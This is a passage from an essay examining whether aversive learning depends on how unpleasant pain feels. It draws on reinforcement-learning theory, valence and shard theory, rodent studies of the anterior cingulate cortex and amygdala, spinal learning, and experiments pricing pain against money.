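While Seymour starts from the painful event, the researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, starts from the moment of choice. He uses "valence" for a brain signal that, when positive, lets the current thought persist and perhaps turn into action. When the signal is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another, partly at random. He compares this to a bacterium that either keeps swimming in the same direction or tumbles and sets off in a new one.

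Byrnes thinks that valence combines the roles of r and V in the worked example. Innate circuits produce negative valence in response to pain-related signals, whatever the person expected. But valence also depends on what the person expects to happen next, so the thought of walking to a shop can be attractive because of the sweets there. The thought of grabbing the bare handle now has negative valence, so the cook drops that idea and acts on the thought of using the cloth, which has positive valence.

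This is motivational valence, which differs from hedonic valence, which is how pleasant a state feels. Byrnes's example is someone who is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. The climb isn't pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater motivates the person. Similarly, the cook may hold her burnt hand under the tap even if the water stings.

Byrnes's account fits the premises about credit assignment and a common scale, because every thought competes through the same signal. It doesn't settle whether that signal depends on an evaluation or on raw nociception, since "pain-related signals" could mean either. Byrnes thinks that pleasantness and motivational valence are different signals in different parts of the brain, and that they feel different, but he suggests that pleasantness is central to how the brain calculates motivational valence. The argument needs only a link like this, in which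 the feeling helps set the strength of later motives, even if it isn't itself the motive.

### An aversion to the pan or to the pain

Even if a bad feeling taught the cook to use a cloth, she may not be using it to avoid a bad feeling. *Shard Theory* is an overview of a research programme on how people and artificial learners acquire values. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever mental processes were active shortly before it, and punishment weakens them. For example, a baby who gets a red lollipop into his mouth becomes more likely to reach for bright red discs, but this doesn't give him the goal of getting rewards.

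The overview supports this with the example of heroin. Most people know heroin would be intensely rewarding, but they don't try to get it, and many avoid it because they expect it to change what they care about. This would be puzzling if learning had given them the single goal of maximising reward.

The same reasoning applies to the cook, although the overview doesn't discuss burns. The punishment weakens the process that made her reach for the handle with her bare hand. She becomes averse to the pan, or to grabbing it without a cloth, and this aversion can guide her even if she never thinks about pain.

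A harmless pill that made burns painless would help distinguish the possibilities. Suppose the cook knows that she has taken it and that a film on the handle will prevent injury. If she only wants to avoid unpleasantness, she has no reason left to fetch a cloth. If she has become averse to the pan itself, she will probably hesitate anyway.

People can also learn to avoid pain itself. The cook takes paracetamol for her throbbing hand, which shows that she wants relief from the pain as well as a healthy hand. Both kinds of learning are compatible with the conclusion that the currency tracks unpleasantness, because that conclusion concerns what caused the aversion, not what the person is averse to.

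Shard theory is still speculative, and the overview itself rates its chances of success as low. The overview suggests that a crude brain might reinforce everything that changed in the 30 seconds before a reward. By that rule, the burn would also discourage humming or turning down the radio, although such accidental lessons should fade with experience. The theory also has no good explanation of how adults get better at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long after making them.

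### Which quantity people feel

The learning rule contains several quantities, and the argument assumes that people feel one of them, the punishment r, as unpleasantness. Other theories suggest that they feel the error, the long-run value, or a rate of change instead. The example of the undrugged cook shows how different these quantities are.

| What she feels | First burn | Second burn | After a great many burns |
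|---|---|---|---|
| The punishment | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| The error when the pan burns her | −8 | −4 | Close to 0 |
| The value of reaching for the pan, just before the burn | 0 | −4 | Close to −8 |
| A rate of change in the body's signals | Depends on how fast they change | Depends on how fast they change | Still bad if the signals change as fast as before |

In *Painful intelligence*, Hyvärinen (2024) develops the view that suffering is an error signal. He thinks it comes mainly from frustration, the failure to get something one wanted or expected. In one version of the theory, frustration occurs when a plan fails to reach its goal. In another, it occurs when a reward is smaller than predicted, which is close to the negative error in the worked example.

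The prediction-error version fails badly for physical pain. By the tenth burn the error is only about −0.02, so a burn that the cook fully expected should hardly feel bad. Hyvärinen avoids this result by using "suffering" only for mental pain. But people also suffer mentally from things they have long expected, such as another day of a chronic illness. He can reasonably reply that they still fail to avoid something they want to avoid, which he counts as frustration. This kind of frustration, though, depends on what people want, not on whether they predicted the outcome correctly.

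Another possibility is that people feel an estimate of long-run value. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) proposes that the immediate enjoyment of something such as food is a quick estimate of how good it will turn out to be, and that the brain can later cancel this estimate. The early estimate helps with credit assignment because it gives the learner useful information before the real benefits arrive. Extended to pain, the theory would treat the unpleasantness of a burn as an early estimate of the harm. It would also suggest how someone might come to like chilli. The burning is a bad sign at first, but no harm follows, so the brain corrects its estimate.

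A preprint from October 2026 identifies feeling with a rate of change. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, starts from a system's overall responsiveness, meaning how much its actions would change if its internal settings changed. A dead system has none. According to Balduzzi, a living system feels bad when its internal signals, such as those from damage receptors and energy stores, move it towards that state, and feels good when they move it away:

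v = (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt)

Here v is valence, λ is the logarithm of responsiveness, and u is an internal signal. If there are several signals, their contributions add up. Changes that bypass these signals are not felt. Balduzzi uses this to explain why a stroke can destroy brain tissue painlessly.

The theory implies that a constant internal signal produces no feeling. Balduzzi accepts that pain which persisted while its signals stayed constant would count against the theory. He points out that weak continuous pain tends to fade, while stronger continuous pain tends to grow as the nervous system becomes more sensitive. This makes the theory harder to refute with a steady toothache, because the signals behind it might still be changing, though someone would have to show that they are.

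Balduzzi also simulated a body that learns how strongly an injury should reduce its activity. The more an injury harmed the body, the more negative the valence it came to produce. But the body learned from measures of its energy and tissue, not from the part of its valence due to damage receptors. When Balduzzi included that part in the responsiveness the body learned to maximise, injuries at first "felt" good, by which he means only that the computer calculated a positive valence (v), and then the body's energy collapsed. The argument requires the body to learn from pain, but in this model it mostly learns to produce pain.

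Experiments suggest that what people feel while learning depends on more than one quantity. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* compared theories using people's feelings in reward tasks. The size of the reward, the prediction error and comparisons with what might have happened all contributed to how they felt. If the same is true of pain, its unpleasantness combines several quantities, and the premise that people feel the punishment signal is only roughly right.

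The conclusion could still hold if the cook feels errors instead of punishments. In the worked example, the two burns produced errors of −8 and −4, and the value of reaching for the pan is half their sum, −6. Her stored aversion would therefore still track the total of how bad the burns felt. The same is true, at least roughly, if she feels any mixture of punishments and errors. But if she feels only the stored value, the feeling results from learning and can't have caused that learning.

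It is also unclear how low a reward must be to count as bad. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) asks whether a learner that receives positive but less than optimal rewards is enjoying itself or suffering. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which choices are best. If we add 10 to each reward in a task with γ = 0.9, every value rises by 100 and every prediction error stays the same. The reward for a burn rises from −8 to +2 and the reward for an uneventful moment rises from 0 to +10, but the learner avoids burns exactly as before.

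People can usually tell a mild pain from a weak pleasure, so a negative reward r can't fully explain unpleasantness. Prediction errors don't have this problem, because zero always means that things went as expected. The brain may also handle bad outcomes separately from good ones. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* mentions a proposal that dopamine signals positive errors and serotonin signals large negative ones, since neurons can't fire at a negative rate. Seymour thinks people learn the values of pain and relief in parallel, with pain as a guide to the worst that might happen and relief as a guide to the best. This would help explain why pain feels different from a missed reward, but the brain would then have to combine the two values before it could use a single scale.

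### What it would take to reach suffering

On most accounts, suffering is more than severe or prolonged unpleasantness, and the missing premise depends on what it adds.

Massin and Kauppinen think that a suffering person has a second unpleasant state besides the pain. If that state also produces a punishment signal, the brain will learn from it. Seymour's best support for this is dread. People often choose to have a painful dental procedure sooner to avoid worrying about it, which suggests that waiting for pain is unpleasant in itself. Dread may not always be bad enough to count as suffering, but it shows that a reaction to pain can affect choices separately from the pain.

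The difficulty is that the brain could link the suffering to the wrong cause. When the cook lies awake at three in the morning, hours after the pan hurt her, she is thinking about her hand and her job. A simple learning rule would punish those thoughts. She would learn to dread going to bed, or to avoid thinking about work, and her aversion to the pan might not change at all.

Her brain could overcome this by replaying the burn. Hyvärinen thinks people learn partly by replaying past mistakes and simulating future ones, and that each replay produces error signals as if the event were happening. The cook might relive grabbing the handle and feel awful each time, which would strengthen her aversion to doing it. He regards much human suffering as a side effect of this kind of learning. Whether she learned anything about pans from a bad night would then depend on what she was replaying.

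Other accounts separate suffering from learning more sharply. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) starts from Metzinger's idea that suffering means identifying with a bad state that one can't escape. It considers a learner with one part that chooses actions and another that handles reward. If the learner's model of itself includes only the part that chooses, punishment comes from outside the self and seems inescapable, so the learner suffers. The paper suggests that a self-model that also included the causes of the punishment would reduce the suffering.

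If this worked without altering the punishments or the learning rule, the learner would acquire the same aversions while suffering less. Its motives would depend on the punishment signal, and perhaps on unpleasantness, but not on suffering. Something similar may be true if suffering is displeasure plus involuntary attention. Byrnes thinks that painful and anxious thoughts persist despite their negative valence because an involuntary attention mechanism, separate from valence, sustains them. On that view, a person could suffer more because she couldn't stop thinking about a pain, even if each moment of it was no more punishing.

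### Whether the argument is circular

Critics could object that the argument is trivial. If a pain is unpleasant only because the person is motivated to get rid of it, then motives vary with unpleasantness by definition.

This objection rests on a confusion between two motives, wanting a present pain to stop and wanting to avoid it later. On the desire view, unpleasantness guarantees only the first. A patient given a sedative that blocks new memories might beg the dentist to stop and still be willing to come back the next day. The conclusion is about the second motive, so it could be false even if the desire view is true.

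Researchers can also measure feeling and motivation separately. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defines "liking" by how pleasant people rate something and "wanting" by whether they are willing to act to get it. It proposes that the two normally go together closely. This is an empirical claim, because people could rate a drink as delicious and still refuse to press a button for it. Researchers can do the same for pain by asking people how unpleasant a shock was and later measuring how much money they will give up to avoid another.

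The objection succeeds against some ways of stating the argument. Seymour calls the reinforcement signal "pain", but calling it that doesn't show that anyone feels it. Byrnes says it should seem "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. This works as an explanation of what he means by valence, but then an action can't be independent evidence about how its consequences felt.

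Circular reasoning is a more serious danger in research on animals, which can't rate how unpleasant something is. In a test of conditioned place avoidance, a rat stays away from a chamber where something happened to it. Researchers often take this as a sign that the event was unpleasant. If they then cite the same avoidance to show that the rat learned from the unpleasantness, they are using one observation as evidence for both claims.

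Researchers need a second measure that doesn't depend on what the rat learned about the chamber. Campero mentions studies in which injured fish prefer places where a local anaesthetic is available. The fish may also have to learn where the anaesthetic is, but its choice concerns relief from a pain it has now. Researchers could then test separately whether a drug that reduced this preference also reduced later avoidance of whatever caused the injury.

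## Experiments on what the brain learns from

Rainville's team used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain felt, but they measured ratings and blood flow, not what the volunteers later avoided. Most experiments that do measure learning use rats and mice. Researchers can silence or excite a small part of a rat's brain, but they have to infer how bad the rat feels from its behaviour.

### Place avoidance and place preference

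The standard test uses a box with two compartments that a rat can easily tell apart. The researcher first records how long the rat spends in each. She then shuts the rat in one compartment after a painful injection and in the other after a harmless one. A day or so later, she lets it roam freely. If it now spends less time where it was in pain, it shows conditioned place avoidance. In another version, the rat receives a painkiller in one compartment, and if it later spends more time there, it shows conditioned place preference. As *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* explains, pharmacologists have long used the same method to test whether drugs of abuse are rewarding.

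The painful injection is usually formalin, an irritant that makes rats lift and lick the injected paw for about an hour. Researchers can compare this immediate reaction with what the rat avoids afterwards. If a brain operation reduces the avoidance but not the immediate reaction, it seems to have removed whatever made the damage signals bad without changing the signals themselves.

### Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex

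In *The affective component of pain in rodents*, Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001) used this test to study the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), the region where hypnotic suggestions about unpleasantness had changed activity in people. They destroyed neurons in the front part of the ACC in rats. These rats still lifted and licked the injected paw as much as intact rats did, but they avoided the formalin compartment less. Destroying neurons further back did not reduce avoidance.

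*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* reports a later experiment with the same method. Rats that had a sham operation cut their time in the formalin compartment from 305 seconds to 184, while rats with ACC damage went from 316 seconds to 365. The rats with ACC damage varied a great deal, so their increase is probably due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was significant.

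*The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments with a test that depends less on memory. The researcher ties off a spinal nerve, which makes one of the rat's hind paws painfully sensitive to touch, and puts the rat in a chamber with a dark half and a light half. Rats prefer the dark. The researcher prods the sensitive paw whenever the rat is in the dark and the normal paw whenever it is in the light. Rats with a sensitive paw spend 60–100% of their time in the light, compared with 20–40% for uninjured rats.

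In one of these experiments, injured rats spent 60–65% of the time in the light before the researchers damaged the ACC and about 30% afterwards, similar to uninjured rats. The pressure that made them pull the paw away did not change. Damage to the hind-paw area of the somatosensory cortex instead made the paw less sensitive in the reflex test, but the rats still moved into the light to protect it. These rats resemble Ploner's stroke patient, who felt something unpleasant but couldn't say clearly what or where it was.

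### Forgetting where it hurt

A rat might fail to avoid the formalin compartment because it didn't mind the formalin, or because it couldn't remember where the injection happened. Experiments on other brain regions give some reason to suspect memory. In *GABAergic neurons of the medial septum play a nodal role*, seven rats with damage to the septum, which has close connections with the hippocampus and its memory for places, reacted normally to the injection but did not avoid the compartment. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Inactivation of the prelimbic rather than infralimbic cortex impairs acquisition and expression*, found that temporarily shutting down a frontal region near the ACC also disrupted formalin avoidance, both while the rats were learning it and when they were tested later.

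The ACC itself seems to help store such memories. *Adrenergic signalling to astrocytes in anterior cingulate cortex* reports that noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases during arousal, acts on cells in the rat ACC to help consolidate the memory of a painful event. *"Bedside-to-Bench"* describes an older finding that timolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, suppresses place avoidance at doses that leave reactions to the injury unchanged. Timolol may have made the pain less unpleasant, but the noradrenaline result suggests that it may also have weakened the rats' memory of the pain.

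Several findings are evidence against a general failure of memory. Rats with ACC damage can still learn to avoid a place where they received electric shocks. In *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*, such rats did worse than normal when tested 30 seconds after the shock but avoided the place normally 24 hours later, so they could evidently remember a bad event for a day.

That result also means some pains can teach avoidance without the ACC. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which Vaccarino and Melzack numbed nerve fibres beneath the ACC, which reduced rats' responses to formalin but not to shock. The ACC may matter more for lasting pain than for brief pain. If so, it is unlikely to be where the brain registers the unpleasantness of every pain.

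In *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, researchers used light to silence ACC neurons in rats only while applying a harmful stimulus. The rats did not significantly avoid the compartment where they had received it, compared with one where they had received a harmless stimulus. When the researchers silenced the neurons during a stronger stimulus, the rats no longer avoided its compartment more than the compartment paired with a weaker one. Because the neurons could work normally at other times, these results rule out the explanation that rats without a working ACC learn the avoidance but can't show it. Silencing the neurons might still have stopped the rats from storing it.

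Fuchs and colleagues discuss the same worry about morphine, that it may merely have made the rats forgetful. A small dose in the ACC made injured rats spend less time in the light but did not change their reflexes. The researchers doubt that forgetfulness explains this, because morphine impairs rats' memory mainly at high doses, and low doses sometimes improve it. They also mention an experiment in which monkeys kept avoiding something at doses of morphine that weakened their reflexes. That suggests the monkeys' memory was working, but it seems to conflict with the claim that morphine removes the motive to avoid pain before it weakens reflexes.

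### Whether the pain was as strong as before

A rat's withdrawal reflex doesn't need the brain, so a normal reflex doesn't show that the rat's sensation of pain is normal, though researchers often conclude that it does. Licking a paw takes more coordination, but Matthies and Franklin found in *Formalin pain is expressed in decerebrate rats but not attenuated by morphine* (1992) that rats still reacted to formalin after surgery had disconnected the forebrain. A rat that pulls back and licks normally might therefore feel less pain than before, or none.

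These experiments show that avoidance depends on something beyond the early damage signals. They don't show that it depends on the pain's unpleasantness rather than its felt intensity, because nobody has measured how intense the rat's pain is. The best evidence that unpleasantness and intensity differ in rats comes from damaging the somatosensory cortex, but the researchers measured a reflex.

Laboratories disagree about what licking means. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, a study of the same region in mice, counts licking, guarding and shaking the paw among measures of the sensory side of pain. Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, treat attending to the paw as a sign that the mouse is bothered. If they are right, Johansen's rats, which licked as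 much as ever, still minded the formalin, and the damage only stopped them from learning from it.

### Teaching avoidance without an injury

Johansen and Fields (2004) tried the reverse experiment in *Glutamatergic activation of anterior cingulate cortex produces an aversive teaching signal*. They injected a chemical that excites neurons into the ACC of uninjured rats and shut them in one compartment. The rats later avoided that compartment. A chemical that blocked excitation in the ACC prevented rats from learning the same avoidance from formalin. Damaging the ACC after training did not remove the avoidance, so the rats didn't need the region to remember where the bad event happened.

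Tang, Ko and colleagues (2005), in *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex*, similarly found that stimulating the ACC made mice freeze, and that the mice later froze in the place where they had been stimulated and at a tone that had accompanied the stimulation. When the team silenced the ACC with a drug, foot shocks no longer produced these memories. This last result seems to conflict with the finding that rats without an intact ACC avoided a place where they had been shocked a day earlier. The two experiments used different species and methods, and they measured different behaviors, freezing in the mice and refusal to enter a compartment in the rats.

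Chemically activating certain receptors in the ACC also strengthened a spinal reflex in Tang's mice, so the ACC can increase the damage signals that the spinal cord produces. Extra nociception probably doesn't explain why the stimulated mice learned, though, because an animal with no injury has very little nociception to amplify.

Other attempts to activate the ACC have had the opposite effect. Fuchs and colleagues describe electrical stimulation that made injured rats protect the sensitive paw less, probably by activating a brainstem system that suppresses pain. Neurons in the region evidently have different functions. An outside researcher quoted in an IASP report on a 2019 study of these circuits said that some ACC neurons differ from what researchers had assumed.

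Artificial activation of the ACC may not feel like anything. Fuchs and colleagues cite an early study in which electrical stimulation of the human ACC had no effect on emotional expression. This is weak evidence, because stimulating another part of the region or using a different current might have produced a feeling. Unlike rats, people can say what stimulation feels like, so studying human patients would be a better way to test whether this teaching signal is linked to unpleasantness.

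### Cells in the amygdala and brainstem

Corder and colleagues searched the basolateral amygdala, an almond-shaped region below the cortex that helps mark events as good or bad, for the neurons responsible. They watched individual neurons through tiny microscopes attached to the heads of nine mice. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. A larger response in this group was associated with a stronger reaction from the mouse.

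The team then gave neurons that fired during pinpricks a receptor that let a drug silence them. Mice with these neurons silenced pulled their paws away as usual but spent less time tending them or trying to escape (14 mice per group). The researchers also put mice on a track for an hour, with one end painfully hot and the other painfully cold. Six untreated mice soon learned to avoid both ends, while seven mice with the neurons silenced went there more often and stayed longer on each visit.

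Mice with silenced cells still avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze, so the drug had not made them fearless. They also learned to prefer sugar water, so they could still learn, although learning about a reward may use different cells. The track experiment has a weakness, because the drug acted throughout the hour. The mice may have learned where the ends were and not minded going there, or they may have minded each time and failed to learn. Their weaker attempts to escape a pinprick favour the first explanation.

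Corder and colleagues call the information that arrives from the spinal cord "emotionally inert" and say that these amygdala neurons turn it into an affective signal. But many of the neurons also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a puff of air to the face, and only about 6% of the recorded neurons responded to natural painful stimuli alone. They also report in their supplementary material that most of the amygdala neurons active during electric shocks never responded to the natural painful stimuli. Many experiments on fear use shocks because they are easy to control, so the results of those experiments may not apply to a burn.

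Oswell and colleagues, in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2026), used a related method to silence neurons in the ACC of mice, targeting those that normally respond to opioids. Mice with nerve injuries showed fewer signs of being bothered by pain, but their reflexes did not change. This is further evidence that reflexes and other reactions depend on different circuits, but it does not show that the mice learn less from pain.

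Han, Soleiman and colleagues (2015), in *Elucidating an Affective Pain Circuit That Creates a Threat Memory*, studied an earlier stage in the route to the amygdala, the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. When they silenced a group of neurons there, mice no longer formed a memory of the threat after a painful event. When they used light to activate the same neurons without any injury, the mice reacted defensively and remembered the threat afterwards. Unlike Corder's manipulation, silencing these neurons also blocked the mice's responses to pain. The silencing may therefore have cut off much of the damage signal, in which case no theory would predict learning.

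A later paper, *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning*, argues that different processes downstream of these neurons produce the immediate defensive reaction and the memory. In the study, eight mice froze when the researchers activated the neurons with rapid pulses of light, whereas six mice without the light-sensitive protein did not. If the paper is right, a mouse's panic during a painful event is an unreliable guide to how much it will learn.

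The parabrachial neurons also respond to things that don't hurt. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* describes mice that learned to fear a tone that came before an expanding dark shape overhead, like a bird of prey diving at them. They could not learn this without the parabrachial neurons. No nociceptor responds to such a shape, so these neurons must signal something more like danger than damage.

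This supports the premise that the brain learns from an evaluation, but makes it harder to identify that evaluation with the unpleasantness of pain. According to *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses*, hormones that signal fullness also activate the neurons. Being full usually isn't unpleasant, though being too full is. So either the neurons' activity feels bad only when it is strong enough or in certain patterns, or it isn't the unpleasantness.

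### Learning from relief

Animals can also learn from pain stopping. King and colleagues, in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain* (2009), gave rats with an injured nerve a spinal painkiller and kept them in one compartment while it worked. These rats came to prefer that compartment, but uninjured rats given the same drug did not. The drug isn't rewarding in itself, so the injured rats had probably been in pain even when nobody was touching them. Another drug, adenosine, made the paw less sensitive to touch but did not lead the rats to prefer a compartment.

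A treatment can therefore calm a reflex without giving the rat anything it wants to go back for. But the painkiller acted on the spinal cord, so it probably reduced the damage signals and the unpleasantness together. Later experiments separate the two better. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* reviews one in which injured rats normally learned to prefer a compartment paired with a non-opioid painkiller. When researchers injected naloxone, which blocks opioids, into the front of the ACC, the rats no longer learned the preference, although the painkiller still reduced the paw's sensitivity to touch.

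Destroying the neurons with opioid receptors in this region had the same effect. Rats without these neurons still learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so their memory for places and rewards still worked. None of the avoidance experiments has such a direct control for memory. Activating the same receptors had the opposite effect. Injured rats learned a preference, but their responses to touch and heat did not change.

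As the argument requires, these experiments change what a rat learns without changing its measured responses to stimulation of the paw. But the opioid signal may be the pleasure of relief rather than the end of unpleasantness. A rat without the signal could stop hurting but not enjoy the relief, much as someone's headache might go away without their noticing.

*Positive emotions and brain reward circuits in chronic pain* (2016) calls unpleasantness the "physiological teaching signal" for avoiding later harm. It also mentions that flies, like rodents and people, come to favour cues that accompany the end of a harmful stimulus. Either flies have something like unpleasantness and relief, or an animal can learn this preference without those feelings. Anyone who takes the preference as proof that rats have feelings would need to explain why it isn't proof that flies do.

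### Pain in a hungry mouse

Researchers can also change an animal's needs instead of operating on its brain. In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State* (2018), Alhadeff and colleagues found that hungry mice reacted less to the lasting, inflammatory pain that formalin causes, though their immediate reactions to harmful stimuli stayed normal. Hunger also made the mice less likely to avoid a place where they had experienced the inflammatory pain. Activating neurons that normally fire during hunger reduced inflammatory pain too, and the effect depended on those neurons' connection with the parabrachial nucleus, the region Han's team had studied.

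A simple reading is that a starving mouse needs to find food more than it needs to rest an inflamed paw, so its brain treats the injury as less bad and learns less from the same injury. This is similar to the example of the cook and the hypothetical opioid, in which her damage signals stayed the same but the punishment shrank.

The experiment can't show how the pain felt, and hunger may have made the inflammation seem weaker as well as less unpleasant. Hungry mice may also have been thinking about food during training and paid less attention to the compartment. Their acute reactions stayed normal, which makes general sluggishness unlikely but doesn't rule out distraction.

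### Prediction errors and warning signals in people

Roy and colleagues, in *Representation of aversive prediction errors in the human periaqueductal gray* (2014), recorded volunteers' brain activity while they chose repeatedly between options that might lead to painful heat. The chances of pain changed, so the volunteers had to keep learning. Activity in the periaqueductal grey, a small region in the middle of the brainstem, matched the prediction error in the update rule. It was higher when pain arrived than when it didn't and, for either outcome, lower the more the volunteer had expected pain.

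The same heat therefore produced a different signal depending on what the person had expected. We would expect this if the brain learns from an assessment rather than from the raw output of nociceptors. But activity that matches an error signal may not be what changes the person's choices, especially since the periaqueductal grey also helps to control pain. We also can't tell from this result whether the error concerned the heat's intensity or its unpleasantness, because ratings of the two are usually closely correlated.

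Learning from pain can make a harmless cue unpleasant. In *Fear Conditioning in an Abdominal Pain Model*, healthy volunteers repeatedly saw a visual sign, usually followed by the painful inflation of a balloon in the rectum. They came to rate the sign as more unpleasant, and towards the end of training it also produced activity in the amygdala. This unpleasantness came after the learning, so the experiment doesn't show that a bad feeling caused the learning.

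The surgeon Paul Brand treated people whose nerve damage, usually from leprosy, left them unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. They repeatedly injured themselves without noticing. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, Brand describes how his team fitted gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light before the pressure became dangerous. The patients understood the signal but often ignored it when they wanted to finish what they were doing.

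The team then replaced it with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. This got the patients' attention, but some switched the device off before doing something that would trigger it and turned it back on afterwards.

Brand's trials weren't controlled experiments, so although they seem to show that a warning of damage has to hurt to change behaviour, other explanations are possible. The shock was more unpleasant than the buzzer, but it was also more intense and harder to ignore, and it excited nociceptors. People act on many painless warnings, such as a low fuel gauge, when they trust them, but a patient who had often heard the buzzer without seeing any injury had little reason to trust it.

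The patients became averse to the shock and learned to avoid it in the easiest way, by using the switch. A cook who could switch off pain might well do the same when handling a heavy pan. Ordinary pain protects people partly because they can't turn it off, so they usually have to stop the damage to stop the feeling.

### Evaluation without feeling

The animal experiments make it likely that much aversive learning depends on signals that the brain computes from nociception and other information, such as hunger and danger. Researchers can block these signals while leaving some reactions to injury intact, and can produce them in an animal with no injury. Each experiment has a plausible alternative explanation, but the alternatives differ from one experiment to the next. Forgetfulness can't explain why mice with silenced neurons made less effort to escape a pinprick, and distraction by hunger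 can't explain the effect of naloxone in the ACC.

These results don't show that rats and mice feel the signals, since every result could be the same if the animals felt nothing. The case that they do feel them is mostly an analogy with people. Hypnosis studies link the ACC with reported unpleasantness, and opioids often leave patients saying that they mind their pain less. It is reasonable to think that similar regions do similar work in a rat, but the analogy is weaker for the parabrachial nucleus because the relevant recordings come mainly from animals.

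A more decisive experiment would use volunteers in whom hypnotic suggestion can change how unpleasant a pain feels without changing how intense it feels. Two symbols would predict the same painful heat, but suggestion would make the heat more unpleasant after one of them. On a later day, without any suggestion, the experimenter would measure how much the volunteers paid to avoid each symbol. If they paid the same for both, despite having rated one pain as much worse, that would cast serious doubt on the premise that people feel the punishment signal as unpleasantness.

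### What the spinal cord can learn

Some learning from harm doesn't need the brain. After an injury, repeated activity in C fibres makes neurons in the spinal cord respond more strongly to later signals, sometimes for hours. This spinal sensitisation is one reason a light touch near a burn can hurt. It happens whether or not the animal is awake. It makes the animal more responsive, but the animal doesn't learn from it which action led to the injury.

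Grau and colleagues found a form of spinal learning that does depend on the animal's own action. In *Instrumental learning within the spinal cord* (1998), they cut the spinal cords of rats so that signals from the hind legs could not reach the brain. One group received a shock to a hind leg whenever the leg hung down, and these rats gradually learned to keep it raised for longer. Other rats received shocks at the same moments, whatever their legs were doing, and didn't learn to raise them. These rats still failed to learn when the researchers later gave them control over the shocks.

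Both groups had the same shocks, so sensitisation alone can't explain the difference. The spinal cord had in effect identified the position of the leg as the cause of the shock. Unless the isolated cord has feelings, which few people believe, this is credit assignment without unpleasantness, and so a counterexample to the claim that all learning from painful events depends on how bad they feel.

The argument can still hold if it covers only the learning that produces motives. Kobayashi (2012), in *Organization of Neural Systems for Aversive Information Processing*, divides the brain's defences into fast, stereotyped escape, learned associations and flexible thought, and suggests that evolution added the more flexible ones later. Spinal learning is more limited than any of these. Grau's rats learned to hold up a leg, but this spinal learning couldn't make them avoid the room where they had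 been shocked, or give up food to stay out of it.

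## Comparing pain with money, food and other goods

A rat would have to weigh a meal against a shock to give up food and avoid a place where it was shocked. Meals and shocks have almost nothing in common, but people make comparisons like this all the time. The cook knows that the pan will burn her and that her dinner is in it. The argument about learning assumes that her brain compares the burn and the dinner on one scale, so that what she learned from being burned can count against what she knows about dinner.

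### Why an animal needs a common measure

The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to a muscle the "final common path", because every reflex that uses the muscle has to act through them. McFarland and Sibly (1975) extended the idea to whole animals in *The behavioural final common path*. An animal can't feed, drink and run away at once, so its tendencies to do these things must converge somewhere, and only one can determine what it does. The one that prevails must differ from the others in some property they all have, such as strength.

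McFarland and Sibly pictured these tendencies as contours on a map. One axis might be how hungry a mouse is, and the other how good its food is. Each contour joins the combinations that make the mouse equally inclined to eat, so a starving mouse with stale crumbs may be on the same contour as a well-fed one with fresh cheese.

An animal could choose between actions without a scale by following a fixed ranking, such as "flee if there is danger, otherwise drink if thirsty, otherwise eat". But it would then never accept danger for any amount of food, and it would starve wherever predators were common. Better evidence for a scale is that animals put up with more harm when the reward is larger. Even this shows only that the animal compares harm and reward at some point before it moves, and it might or might not feel anything when it does.

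### Pleasure as the measure

In *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992), the French physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that the measure is pleasure, with pain and discomfort as negative amounts. The idea grew out of his experiments on warmth and cold, which felt pleasant when they brought the body closer to its normal temperature, as in Mower's study. Because how pleasant something feels depends on what the body needs, an animal that sought the most pleasure would usually do what was good for it.

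In *Money versus pain* (1986), Cabanac paid volunteers to hold a sitting position without a chair, which makes the thighs hurt more and more. The time they held out rose with the logarithm of the rate of pay, so raising the rate from one franc to two would add as much time as raising it from two to four. Volunteers gave up roughly when a few more seconds of pain stopped being worth the money.

These times show that people trade pain against money, but not that they do so by comparing pleasure. Someone might hold out because she needs the money for rent, even though paying rent gives her little pleasure. Cabanac could say that she expects to feel worse if she can't pay it, and he may be right, but the times don't show that. They also don't show whether people stopped because of the pain's intensity or its unpleasantness, because both grow as the legs tire.

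Other researchers have since put a price on pain more directly. In *The price of pain* (Slimani, Rainville and Roy, 2018), three groups of 30 volunteers accepted or declined shocks to the ankle in return for money. The shocks ranged from barely painful to the most the person would tolerate, and there were 16 sums between nothing and $5. In *Distraction from pain depends on task demands and motivation*, researchers made each person 26 offers of between nothing and $3 for heat that the person would rate at 60 out of 100. They then calculated the sum each person would accept 95% of the time, setting individual prices because people differ so much in how much money they will accept.

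People trade off pain against mental effort as well as money. Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, in which volunteers had to choose between the two.

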